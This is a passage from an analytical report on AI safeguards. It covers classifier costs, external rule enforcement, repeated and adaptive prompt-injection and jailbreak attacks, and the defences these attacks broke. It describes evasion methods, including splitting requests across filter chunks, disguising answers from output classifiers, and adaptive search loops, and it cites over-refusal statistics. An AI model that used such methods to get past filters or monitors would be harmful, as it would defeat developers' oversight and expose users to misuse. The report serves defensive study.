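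Splitting text into chunks also removes context that the filter may need. An attacker could spread a harmful request over several chunks, none of which looks dangerous by itself. Whether an agent's command is acceptable may also depend on something the user said thousands of words earlier. Chunking is therefore better for finding a harmful passage than for judging a whole session.

### Enforcing the rule outside the context

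A rule that a separate program enforces cannot weaken as the context grows, because it doesn't depend on the model's attention. *SAFEHARNESS* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) compared enforcing a rule this way with only stating it in the prompt. Agents had to move an object with a simulated robot arm without touching a nearby obstacle. With the prompt alone, an agent built on GPT-6 Astra avoided the obstacle in 34.4% of episodes, even though its reasoning often mentioned the obstacle.

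In the researchers' own system, software stores the obstacle's position outside the model's context. The agent proposes a route, and if the gripper or the object would come too close to the obstacle, a program rejects the route and the agent has to propose another. A similar step picks a safe direction for grasping and releasing the object. With these checks, the same agent avoided the obstacle in 91.9% of episodes and finished 81.2% of its tasks, up from 50.0% without them.

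Xu and colleagues mention context dilution as one reason for this design, since the context can reach tens of thousands of tokens before the arm gets near the obstacle. But their results suggest that dilution was not the main reason the prompt failed. The model avoided the obstacle more often, in 62.5% of episodes, when it had no library of stored skills. Those skills came from scenes without obstacles, and the agent tended to replay them unchanged. The new system also helped the agent plan, so the improvement does not measure the effect of enforcement alone. An external check is attractive because it works whether a long context or something else led the agent to neglect the rule.

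Sometimes the simplest way to enforce a rule is to remove the means of breaking it. When Shin removed the tools that let models avoid opening files one by one, compliance rose from 0% to 75%.

The case for external checks gets stronger as the number of rules grows. If a model follows each of ten rules 95% of the time, and the failures are independent, it will follow all ten only about 60% of the time. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) use this reasoning in *StateGate* to argue for moving as many rules as possible out of the prompt. Their software divides a job into stages. It lets the agent move to the next stage only when a program finds evidence that the current one is finished, such as the right files on disk, and it ignores the agent's own claim to have finished.

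Huang and colleagues prove that compliance with these external rules does not depend on the length of the context, assuming that the program always determines whether the agent may continue. Their experiment had one task, which was to find a hidden flaw in a piece of software. The agent under StateGate found the flaw, and three other set-ups missed it. One of those three produced over 25,000 files of readable code and analysed 19 of them.

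Not every rule can move. Huang and colleagues set four conditions:

- A program must be able to decide whether the agent has met the rule.
- The agent's work must leave evidence for the program to check.
- The rule must apply at a boundary between stages.
- Deleting the rule from the prompt must not remove anything else that the model needs to know.

A ban on sending email outside the company is easy to enforce this way, but a rule against revealing anything that might embarrass a customer is harder because it requires judging what counts as embarrassing. A filter built on a language model could make that judgement, but it can also overlook evidence in a long input. Rules that need this kind of judgement therefore have to stay in the prompt, where reminders are still useful.

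### Is this forgetting?

An instruction diluted by a long context is still in that context, and the model can usually find it. Dilution is therefore different from an employee forgetting a phishing lesson, although people often describe it as forgetting. Zhu and Yuan checked this by copying the conversation at each failure and asking the model in the copy to state the rule. In 88.6% of the failures, the model could state the rule it had not applied.

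Most of the employees interviewed in the 2024 Swiss phishing trial were in a similar position, so a reminder can help in both cases without teaching anything new. Asking an agent to repeat its rules is therefore a poor test of whether it will follow them.

Some of these failures may be counting errors. At turn 50, models could always recite numerical rules, such as word limits, but obeyed them only 79% of the time. In all five of these failures, the model had miscounted within its own answer. A reminder of the limit would probably not have helped, but a program that counts the words would have.

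Dilution also differs from human forgetting in that it depends on how much text is added rather than how much time passes. An employee's memory of a lesson fades over weeks, whether or not any phishing emails arrive. A model can resume a conversation after a month exactly where it stopped, but an hour of heavy work may add enough text to weaken a rule. Reminders should therefore be scheduled by tokens rather than by days, or even turns.

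A fresh session removes the dilution completely, because the context is short again and the weights have not changed. Employees cannot start over like that. A fresh session also erases everything the model has learned about the task, unless software carries notes across. Some systems shorten a long conversation by replacing it with a summary. If the summary leaves out a rule, the model no longer has it, and the software has to supply the full text again rather than just a reminder of the rule.

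## What do safeguards cost to run?

Software that repeats a rule every few turns makes the model process the rule again each time, and a filter that reads a document in 128 pieces has to run 128 times. These safeguards use more of the operator's computing power, and users face delays and wrongly blocked requests. Protecting people is expensive too, but those costs grow differently.

The main expense of phishing training is employees' working time. If 10,000 employees each take a one-hour course every year, the training takes 10,000 hours a year. A warning takes only seconds to read, but employees see warnings repeatedly. At 100 warnings per person per year and five seconds per warning, the same employees would spend about 1,400 hours a year reading them, assuming they read them all.

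Hardening a model takes a great deal of computing and staff time, but the developer does it only once per release, however many people use the model. A filter usually costs less to build, but it has to run on every user request and the model's answer to it.

The same formula describes all of these:

total cost = *F* + *N* × (*c* + *p* × *h*)

- *F* is the fixed cost of creating the safeguard, such as a training run or a year's course.
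- *N* is the number of exchanges or, for people, the number of messages they handle.
- *c* is the cost of checking one exchange. For a warning, this is the reader's time and attention.
- *p* is the false-positive rate, the share of harmless exchanges that the safeguard blocks. Almost all exchanges are harmless, so *N* × *p* is close to the number of wrong blocks.
- *h* is the harm from one false positive, such as the time a user loses.

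The formula leaves out the damage from attacks that succeed, so it can only compare safeguards that stop roughly the same attacks. It also fits people less well than it fits filters, since people may get through a repeated warning faster only because they have stopped reading it.

### When is hardening cheaper than a filter?

Suppose that hardening a model costs $2 million and adds nothing to the cost of each exchange, while a filter costs $200,000 to build and a tenth of a cent per exchange to run. (These figures are invented.) If both block the same share of harmless requests, hardening becomes the cheaper choice after

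($2,000,000 − $200,000) ÷ $0.001 = 1.8 billion exchanges

A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would soon pass that number. A tool for one law firm never would.

A developer that releases models often has more reason to use a filter, because it must pay to harden each new model, while a separate filter can often guard the next one with little change. A filter is also often the only option for a company that builds its product on another developer's model and can't change the weights.

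False positives can cost more than computing. If a wrong block wastes a dollar's worth of a user's time, a false-positive rate of 0.05% adds 50% to the filter's running cost in this example, and a rate of 0.38% adds almost 400%. Both rates come from real filters.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published costs for several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that cut the success rate of machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The filters are based on a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content they should allow, such as recipes for mustard, and the kinds they should block, such as recipes for mustard gas.

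To build the 2025 version, Anthropic used Claude to turn the constitution into many invented requests and answers. Software translated some of these into other languages and rewrote others in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers then trained two classifiers on the results, one to check what users type and one to check what the model writes. They added harmless requests from a contractor to reduce false positives.

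Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak of the first prototype, meaning a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of computing power, and Anthropic accepted that such a system might not be practical to deploy.

The revised version increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and the share of conversations in which Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic measured refusals on a random sample of 5,000 conversations, so the increase amounts to about 19 conversations. It was not statistically significant, and the true figure could have been close to zero or noticeably higher than 0.38 points. In a week-long public test, the classifiers withstood attacks for five days before one participant found a universal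 jailbreak.

### Checking the answer together with the question

Further testing revealed two types of attack that the paired classifiers handled badly. In one, the attacker scatters pieces of a harmful request through a harmless text, which gets the request past the input classifier. In the other, the attacker has the model disguise its answer so that the output classifier can't recognise it as harmful without seeing the question.

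These disguises also make the model less capable, and so less useful to the attacker. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on a set of very hard science questions under two such attacks. It got 74.2% right normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that a better disguise might reduce the model's capability less.

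The remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. It checks the question first, then checks the answer in small batches as the model writes it, so it can stop an answer halfway. This took about 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers, because a larger classifier now had to read everything the model wrote.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

Most exchanges are obviously harmless and don't need an expensive check. Anthropic therefore built a cascade of two classifiers. A small one screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a larger one, which makes the final decision.

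The small classifier cost about a third as much to run as the large one, and it passed on about 10% of traffic. If the large classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost of the cascade is:

1/3 + 10% × 1 ≈ 0.433

The first stage is cheap to run, but it accounts for about 77% of the total (0.333 ÷ 0.433) because it runs on everything.

The small classifier can raise many false alarms, since each one triggers an extra check rather than a refusal. But it must miss few attacks, because any attack it lets through never reaches the second stage. If each stage caught 95% of attacks and their errors were independent, the cascade would catch only about 90%. Anthropic set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from its earlier tests.

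The whole system cost 5.4 times less than the single exchange classifier. A newer, better-engineered large classifier would have cut the cost by a factor of three by itself. The cascade accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8, somewhat less than the 2.3 that the simple calculation predicts, perhaps because that calculation uses round figures (a third and 10%).

### Replacing the first stage with a probe

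The cascade always used at least a third of a unit of compute per exchange, even if it passed on very few exchanges. To reduce this further, Anthropic replaced the small classifier with a probe, which reuses activations Claude already computes. A probe needs hundreds of thousands of arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate language model needs about 8 billion.

In a month of real traffic, the probe passed 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. With the probe's cost rounded down to zero, the average is now:

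0 + 5.5% × 1 = 0.055

This is about an eighth of 0.433, which matches the saving Anthropic reports. Together with the earlier reduction by a factor of 5.4, it means the final system uses less than a fortieth of the computing that the single exchange classifier needs. The final system also uses 3.5% as much computing as the older pair of classifiers. If that pair still added about 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, the new system adds less than 1%.

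In the invented example, a filter that costs 40 times less to run would stay cheaper than hardening for the first 72 billion exchanges, instead of the first 1.8 billion.

The probe has to judge an answer before it is finished, but each of its training examples carries one label for the whole exchange. Two exchanges may open with the same harmless paragraph, but only one later turns dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe's estimate of the chance of harm in that paragraph towards 50%. Anthropic's method gives the most weight to the tokens that the probe rates most likely to be harmful. Rating the shared opening as harmless then adds little to the training penalty, while a confident false alarm adds a lot. The method also averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd word can't stop an answer.

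When the probe passes an exchange on, the final score gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. This combination did better than either one alone. The probe's results overlapped less with the classifier's than two separate classifiers' results did with each other, which supports the idea that a second check helps more when it uses different evidence. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often.

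### Did the cheaper filter protect as well?

Anthropic paid up to $35,000 for a successful method to red-teamers, people who attack a system so that its developer can find the weaknesses. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Computing, with the older pair as 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Rate per thousand queries | Share of real traffic refused |
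|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly saves computing, but its gain in protection is less certain because its rate is based on a single vulnerability. At the older pair's rate, red-teamers would have found between three and four vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries. If discoveries were independent, they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Anthropic also changed the rewards and half of the questions between campaigns, and the filters guarded different Claude models.

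Universal jailbreaks became rarer too. Red-teamers found four that worked on the older pair, after 27 hours of effort on average, and one that worked on the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. They found none for the cascade, but experts outside the bounty programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. So a bounty programme's failure to find a universal jailbreak is weak evidence that none exists. The same applies to the final system, for which red-teamers also found none in 1,736 hours.

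The final system refused 0.05% of real traffic, about a third less than the 0.073% that the older system refused when the researchers rebuilt it for comparison. Anthropic instead compares the 0.05% with the 2025 figure of 0.38%, which makes the improvement look sevenfold. The two systems in between refused even less than the final one.

All these systems screen for a narrow set of dangers, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Keeping false positives this low would probably be harder for a broader or vaguer category.

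### Ten harmful exchanges in a million

A false-positive rate of 0.05% sounds negligible, but it has to be set against how rare real attacks are. Suppose that ten of a million exchanges are harmful and that a filter catches 90% of them. It makes nine correct flags. The other 999,990 exchanges are harmless, and the number it flags by mistake depends on the false-positive rate:

- At 0.05%, it wrongly flags about 500, so fewer than 2% of its flags are correct.
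- At 0.38%, it wrongly flags about 3,800, and roughly one flag in 400 is correct.

This is the base-rate problem. When a test looks for something rare, most of its flags are false even if the test is very accurate. Detecting every attack would add only one correct flag, which would hardly change the proportion. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.0009%.

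Blocking 500 answers wrongly to block nine correctly is worthwhile if one harmful answer does more than about 56 times as much damage as one wrong block. At the higher rate, it would have to do more than about 420 times as much. Help with a chemical weapon easily exceeds both thresholds, but a rude poem exceeds neither.

People might soon ignore alarms that were wrong 98% of the time, whereas a filter goes on blocking after 500 mistakes.

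The burden falls on users instead, some far more than others. If 1% of exchanges concern chemistry or biology and all the false positives occur there, an overall false-positive rate of 0.05% means that 5% of harmless requests on those subjects are blocked. A chemist could have harmless requests blocked several times a week, while most other people never would.

An operator who hears customers complain about a filter can relax it or switch it off. There will be pressure to do so, because false positives annoy customers while prevented attacks usually go unnoticed. False alarms can therefore weaken a software safeguard much as they wear down an employee's attention, but they do so through the operator's decision rather than a change in the filter's own behaviour. Anthropic later judged that refusals and computing costs had limited the practical use of its 2025 system.

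The people who review the flags can also become habituated. If they spend five minutes on each one, a million exchanges would give them about 42 hours of work at the lower rate and 317 hours at the higher. At best, they would see about 56 false alarms for every real attack, which could lead to approval fatigue.

### What hardening costs while the model runs

Hardening adds no separate check, so *c* is close to zero, but it can still produce false positives. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests may also refuse harmless ones that resemble them, which researchers call over-refusal. For example, it may refuse a nurse who asks about a fatal dose or a novelist who asks about a poison.

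Hardening can also make a model worse at ordinary tasks, as it did with the Llama model that learned to ignore the last instruction. The developer bears such a loss on every exchange, so it belongs inside the brackets of the formula, next to the false positives. A loss as large as that model's would outweigh any saving from not running a filter.

Better-designed training avoided that loss, but a developer still has to test for over-refusal and lost skills after every round of hardening, and this testing adds to the fixed cost.

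These side effects are also harder to adjust than a filter's. A filter produces a score, and its operator can quickly change the threshold or set a different one for each customer. Over-refusal built into the weights affects every customer until the developer retrains the model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use in June 2026, it also gave a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers the same underlying model, under the name Claude Mythos 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas. Anthropic would have needed to train a second model if all of the protection had been in the weights.

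### Passing the request to a weaker model

So far, this section has treated each false positive as a refusal. Operators can also lower the formula's total by making each false positive less harmful, which reduces *h* instead of *p*.

When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model at the time, answers it instead. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to carry out the high-risk requests. A student whose harmless question about cell biology is flagged still gets a good answer, though not the best one available.

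Because a false positive now does less harm, the operator can accept more of them. Anthropic tuned these classifiers conservatively, accepting that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure can't be compared directly with the earlier filters' 0.05% of exchanges, because a session can contain many exchanges and the new filters cover more subjects. If a typical session had 20 exchanges and a flagged session had one flag, 5% of sessions would be 0.25% of exchanges, five times the earlier rate. Users would be no worse off overall if a weaker answer did them less than a fifth of the harm of a refusal.

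The people in cybersecurity and biology who would gain most from a better model most often go without it, and for some users a weaker answer is not much better than a refusal. In its help pages, Anthropic tells people in cybersecurity to expect frequent fallbacks from Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and it does not recommend either model for professional biology research or drug development. The filters catch a large fraction of the biology requests that Anthropic regards as dual-use, meaning useful for both good and harm.

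Fallback also creates work for companies that build products on the model. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) shows developers how to detect a block and pass the request to Opus 4.8, either on Anthropic's servers or in their own software. Users can at least see when an answer came from the weaker model.

The method depends on a second model that is good enough to be useful but too weak to be dangerous. Finding one may get harder as models improve. A future fallback model could be as capable as Fable 5 is now, and it would need its own filters.

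### Holding back a release

A filter can also delay a model's release. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The pause had already delayed some launches.

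News reports tended to conflate the pause on releases with another decision that Amodei announced in the same essay, to delay training Anthropic's next-generation model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the training delay was meant to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, which is how well it follows people's intentions and values. Only the pause on releases depends on the filters.

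A delayed launch adds to the fixed cost *F* in the formula, because the company loses revenue and its customers wait longer for a better model. This happens however little each check costs to run, which weakens the simple contrast between hardening as expensive at the start and filters as expensive in use. The probe made checking very cheap, but a more capable model can do more damage with each answer that gets through, so the filter has to miss fewer attacks.

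Anthropic could presumably have released the new models with stricter thresholds and accepted more false alarms, as it did with Fable 5 in June. It waited instead, which suggests that no setting of the existing classifiers both stopped enough misuse and left the models useful enough to sell.

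## What happens when attackers can keep trying?

Developers often rate a safeguard by how many single attacks get past it, but an attacker who fails once can try again. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the result of one try has no bearing on the next, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Here 1 − *p* is the chance that one try fails, and raising it to the power *k* gives the chance that all *k* tries fail.

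Repeated attempts work on people as well as models. If each phishing email has a 10% chance of fooling an employee, eight emails have a 57% chance of fooling them at least once. The employees in San Diego received eight emails, the median email fooled 10% of them, and over 56% clicked at least once. The close match is partly luck, because some emails fooled far more people than others, and some employees are more careful.

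The formula also shows how many more tries an attacker needs against a better safeguard. When *p* is small, an attacker needs about 0.69 ÷ *p* tries for an even chance of success, which is 69 tries at 1% and 693 at 0.1%. An employee would surely notice 693 phishing emails, but 693 requests to a model can go unnoticed unless its developer has built something that counts them.

Real tries are rarely independent, though. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan, in which strong prompt injections succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If tries were independent, a 4.7% chance per try would give 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. The actual rates are probably lower because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If an attack had a 7.5% chance per try in 63%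 of scenarios and no chance in the rest, the success rates would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%, which nearly match Gray Swan's results. Other mixtures would also fit, but in some scenarios all 100 tries must have failed.

Nobody can work out a model's resistance to 100 attempts from its resistance to one, so testers have to measure it directly. *AutoPI* (2026) repeats the advice that every published attack success rate should state how many attempts the attacker had.

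### Repetition or learning?

Attacking a model has several advantages over attacking an employee. A new session returns the model to the state it was in before the last attempt. The attacker can also read the model's replies, automate the search for a successful attack, and then use that attack on every other copy of the model.

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) tested this kind of attack in 21 scenarios. In each, one language model tries to get another to break a rule, for instance by accepting a conference paper whose review scores are too low. After each failure, the attacker sees the reply and tries something else, up to 15 times. The defender starts every round in a new session.

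The first attempt never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and it succeeded in 1% of contests against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Within 15 rounds, attackers had succeeded at least once in 7.9% of contests against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini. These rates were still rising when the contests ended. An earlier abstract by Jain and colleagues gave slightly higher rates, from 8.3% to 19.0%.

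Repetition alone could explain much of this rise. At a 1% chance per try, at least one of 15 independent tries would succeed 14% of the time, which is not far below Gemini's 16.8%. For the other two models, no successes in 315 first attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from zero to about 1%. Repetition might therefore explain anywhere from none to all of their rise.

A separate experiment gives better evidence that attackers learn. In three of the scenarios, Jain and colleagues let some attackers see their earlier attempts and the defender's replies, and hid this record from others. Each attacker had 15 tries per contest. Attackers with the record won 13 of 36 contests, and those without it won none. This may be partly because an attacker without the record can make nearly the same attempt 15 times, which is less useful than 15 independent tries. Opus 4.6 won 11 of the 13 as the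 attacker and GPT-5.4 won two, so the value of feedback seems to depend on how well the attacker can use it.

### When the defender remembers

An employee who has seen one suspicious email may look more carefully at the next. Jain and colleagues tested whether models also benefit from experience by giving some defending models a record of earlier rounds. With the record, the share of contests in which attacks succeeded fell from 57.4% to 31.5%.

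Almost all of that gain came from one of the three scenarios, in which the model extracts tasks from meeting notes. In that scenario, attackers won 13 of 18 contests when the defender had no memory and only one when it did. In a scenario about a secret password, they won 13 without memory and 11 with it. In the scenario about review scores, they won five with or without memory. Memory therefore helps against some attacks, perhaps those that look suspicious only when the model can compare several versions.

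An attacker can remove the protection of a shared history by opening a new session, and an email agent that reads every message in a separate context never has it. A long history can also help the attacker, as when users kept pressing models for something harmful and the models gradually went along.

### One weakness, many copies

Suppose that one company has 1,000 employees, and each has a 1% chance of falling for a certain email, independently of the others. Another company has 1,000 agents that are identical copies of one model, and there is a 1% chance that the email fools that model. On average, the email fools ten victims at either company, but the risks are very different:

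| | 1,000 independent people | 1,000 identical copies |
|---|---|---|
| Average number fooled | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that nobody is fooled | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance that more than 20 are fooled | Under 0.2% | 1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 are fooled | Practically zero | 1% |

Which company is safer depends on what the attacker wants. If one stolen password is enough to get into the network, the employees are the greater risk, because somebody will almost certainly click. The copies are the greater risk if the damage grows with the number of victims, because a company that could survive ten hijacked accounts might not survive 1,000.

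The copies are riskier still because an attacker can practice on a private copy of the model. An attacker who tries 100 different emails there has a 63% chance of finding one that works, assuming independent tries, and can then send only that email to the company, where all the agents fall for it. An attacker targeting employees can learn which email works only by sending emails to them, which gives someone the chance to report one.

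Real copies behave a little differently from one another, partly because each agent has its own context. Jain and colleagues measured how well attacks carry over by replaying 62 successful series of attempts. The replays worked 67.2% of the time against the model each series had originally succeeded against, and 11.8% of the time against the other two models.

Using several developers' models would therefore limit the damage from one discovery, but how much depends on which model the attack was found on. Attacks found on GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 replays, while attacks found on Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. Models also have different weak points, so an attacker who knows which one a company uses can choose an attack that suits it. Each model faced 60 contests in each scenario. Opus leaked the secret password in 30 and Gemini in three, while Gemini accepted forged review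 scores in 26 and Opus in none.

People's mistakes aren't fully independent either. About 30% of the staff in San Diego fell for the same email about vacation policy. But they had different habits and suspicions, so no email came close to fooling all of them.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Many defences have done well against a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve of these defences with methods that adapt to each one. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

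In all of their methods, the attacker repeats a cycle of proposing some text, scoring how close it came to success, keeping the most promising versions and revising them. In some tests a language model proposed the text, in others an algorithm worked directly from the target model's internal calculations, and in others people did the work by hand.

| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
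|---|---|---|
| Text added to the prompt | Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching, RPO | 95% or more |
| Hardening | Circuit breakers, StruQ, Meta SecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | About 90% or more |
| Filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden test | MELON | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |
| Hidden test | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

Most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Meta SecAlign, for example, let through about 2% of the standard AgentDojo attacks and 96% of the adaptive ones. Hidden tests, such as MELON, rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request. If the agent takes the same action again, the outside content must have prompted it.

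Prompt sandwiching reminds the model of the user's request by repeating it after the outside content. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it lowered the success rate of a fixed attack from 30% to 21% and that of the adaptive attack from 100% to 95%. A more specific reminder, which told the model to distrust any later addition that contradicted the original material, did better in Jain and colleagues' test. Across six scenarios, attackers won 40.7% of contests without it and 25.9% with it. Their wins fell from 23 of 90 to none in the two scenarios that relied on forged authority, but stayed at 18 of 45 in the password scenario. These attackers had only 15 tries, so the reminder might have failed more often against a longer attack.

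#### The human attackers

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote injections for agents doing office work, watched each agent's reasoning and actions, and revised their text. The organisers did not tell them which agents had a defence.

Competition participants and the researchers' search software both attempted the same 29 scenarios. In each one, at least one participant succeeded, while the software succeeded in 69% with up to 800 tries per scenario. The comparison was uneven because the software made only one run per scenario, while up to several hundred people worked on it separately. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the software.

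Most submissions failed, even though the crowd as a whole always succeeded. In one scenario with a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded with no defence and 0.4% succeeded against the MELON defence. A defence that lets through one attempt in 250 would stop most lone scammers, but several hundred people who can all keep submitting will probably get past it.

#### How hard were the attacks?

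Nasr and colleagues assume that attackers have plenty of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence can be broken, not how much effort that takes. They consider a defence insecure if a cluster of computers can break it in a day. A company that wants to deter ordinary criminals might reasonably disagree, since most criminals will look for an easier victim first.

The attacks on the office agents took little effort, however. For almost every combination of model and defence, the median successful search took fewer than 100 tries. The attacker also had help that a real service could withhold. When the target was a filter, the attacking software received the filter's confidence score after every try, which showed whether it was getting closer to succeeding.

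The percentages do not rank the defences, because the researchers tested each one on the kind of task it was designed for and chose the attack they thought most likely to beat it. The difference between 96% for one defence and 90% for another may therefore reflect the different tests. The researchers also warn that failing to break a defence would not prove it secure.

### What do newer models withstand?

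Developers have since made their models much harder to attack. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against the browser agent of Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, in 129 test scenarios. On a more general test by Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 calls it the company's most robust model to date on an external test of prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every such test.

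OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 are success rates for single attempts. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions, succeeded about 0.05% of the time against the Sol version. Attacks hidden in outside content succeeded 3.77% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 18 hidden attacks or about 1,400 direct ones. Real attempts aren't independent, so these numbers give only a rough idea of the difference.

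A model's resistance to attack also depends on what it is doing. VentureBeat reports that one type of attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed all 200 times in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. Added safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

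#### Better attackers against the same weights

The low failure rates on recent tests may partly reflect weak attacks. Gray Swan's benchmark grew out of a public competition (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), and developers now test new models with attacks that people wrote for older ones. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that recent Gemini models fail on fewer than 1% of these transferred attacks. They then built a stronger attacker to test whether the problem was close to solved.

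The attacker consists of 16 agents that share notes and see one another's best attempts. Together they have 320 tries at each of 100 scenarios. The target is an agent doing a job for a user, and the attackers can write in one piece of the outside content it reads. They succeed if the agent takes a particular unrelated action, such as recording someone's blood pressure when it should be booking a tutor.

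Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant of the seven models tested. When it also played the attacker, with Google's external defences switched off, the attack succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 tries and 34% within 320. At a constant rate, it would have succeeded in about 26% within 320 tries. The faster rise suggests that the attacker improved as it went, although with only 100 scenarios it could be chance. The same attacker beat each of the other six models, three older Geminis and three open-weight models, in at least 90% of scenarios.

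These results may overstate the danger, because the actions were harmless. A model that records a blood-pressure reading on a stranger's instructions might still refuse to send out a password. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless actions to test whether the model separates instructions from data or merely detects harm. They add that an attacker can sometimes combine harmless steps into a harmful result.

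The attacker's ability made a large difference. Three weaker Gemini models never beat Gemini 4 Argon within 150 tries, so a developer that tested only with those attackers would have recorded perfect resistance. Hardening doesn't fade while the weights stay frozen, but it can protect less as attackers get better models. An employee's training can also protect less as scams improve, though the employee may hear about the new scams.

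Attackers also succeeded more often when they could reuse methods that had already worked. In one test, Gemini 4 Argon attacked the older Gemini 3.8 Flash without any stored methods and succeeded in 65% of scenarios within 150 tries. When the software saved each successful method for use in later scenarios, Argon succeeded in 95%.

### What a real service can do

The attackers in these experiments could fail hundreds of times without consequences. A company that runs a model can limit how many requests each account makes, ban accounts that keep attacking, give away less information and update its safeguards.

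A simple calculation shows what bans achieve. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, gets the account banned with probability *q*, and otherwise fails unnoticed. The chance that an account succeeds before the company bans it is:

*p* ÷ (*p* + *q*)

With *p* at 1% and *q* at 20%, this is 4.8%, whereas an attacker with unlimited tries would almost certainly succeed eventually. An attacker who can open new accounts will still eventually succeed, but will lose *q* ÷ *p*, or 20, accounts on average per success. That is a minor nuisance if a new account takes only an email address, but if it requires a verified identity or a company contract, losing 20 may outweigh the benefit of the attack.

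The formula also shows why hardening and bans work well together. If hardening cuts *p* to 0.1%, the attacker loses 200 accounts per success instead of 20.

False positives limit how strict a company can be. In the earlier example, a filter with an overall false-positive rate of only 0.05% wrongly flagged one in 20 harmless questions about chemistry or biology. A company that banned people at the first flag would soon lose the chemists among its users, so it has to wait for a pattern of flags, which gives an attacker more tries.

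Bans and limits also suit jailbreaks better than prompt injections, because banning the account that received an injection would punish the victim. A company can still look for the same suspicious text in many customers' inboxes, much as a mail gateway does with spam. It can also watch for attackers who test injections on their own accounts. It can't observe tests on an open-weight model running on the attacker's computer, although attacks developed there may not work on a different model.

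#### Hiding information

Attackers learn less if the service hides its filter scores and the model's reasoning. When Kurakin and colleagues hid the reasoning from an attacker of moderate ability, its success rate within 150 tries fell from 39% to 27% against Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 8% to zero against Gemini 4 Argon. But the stronger attacker still beat Gemini 4 Argon in 34% of scenarios without seeing the reasoning. Keeping a defence's design secret also offers little protection by itself. The software beat MELON in 76% of cases even though it had no information that MELON was in use.

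In an ordinary prompt injection, the attacker sees very little. An attacker who sends the injection by email, for example, doesn't learn why the victim's assistant refused it. Most of these experiments therefore resemble attacks by someone who has already practiced on a similar system, rather than by someone sending untested emails.

#### Updates

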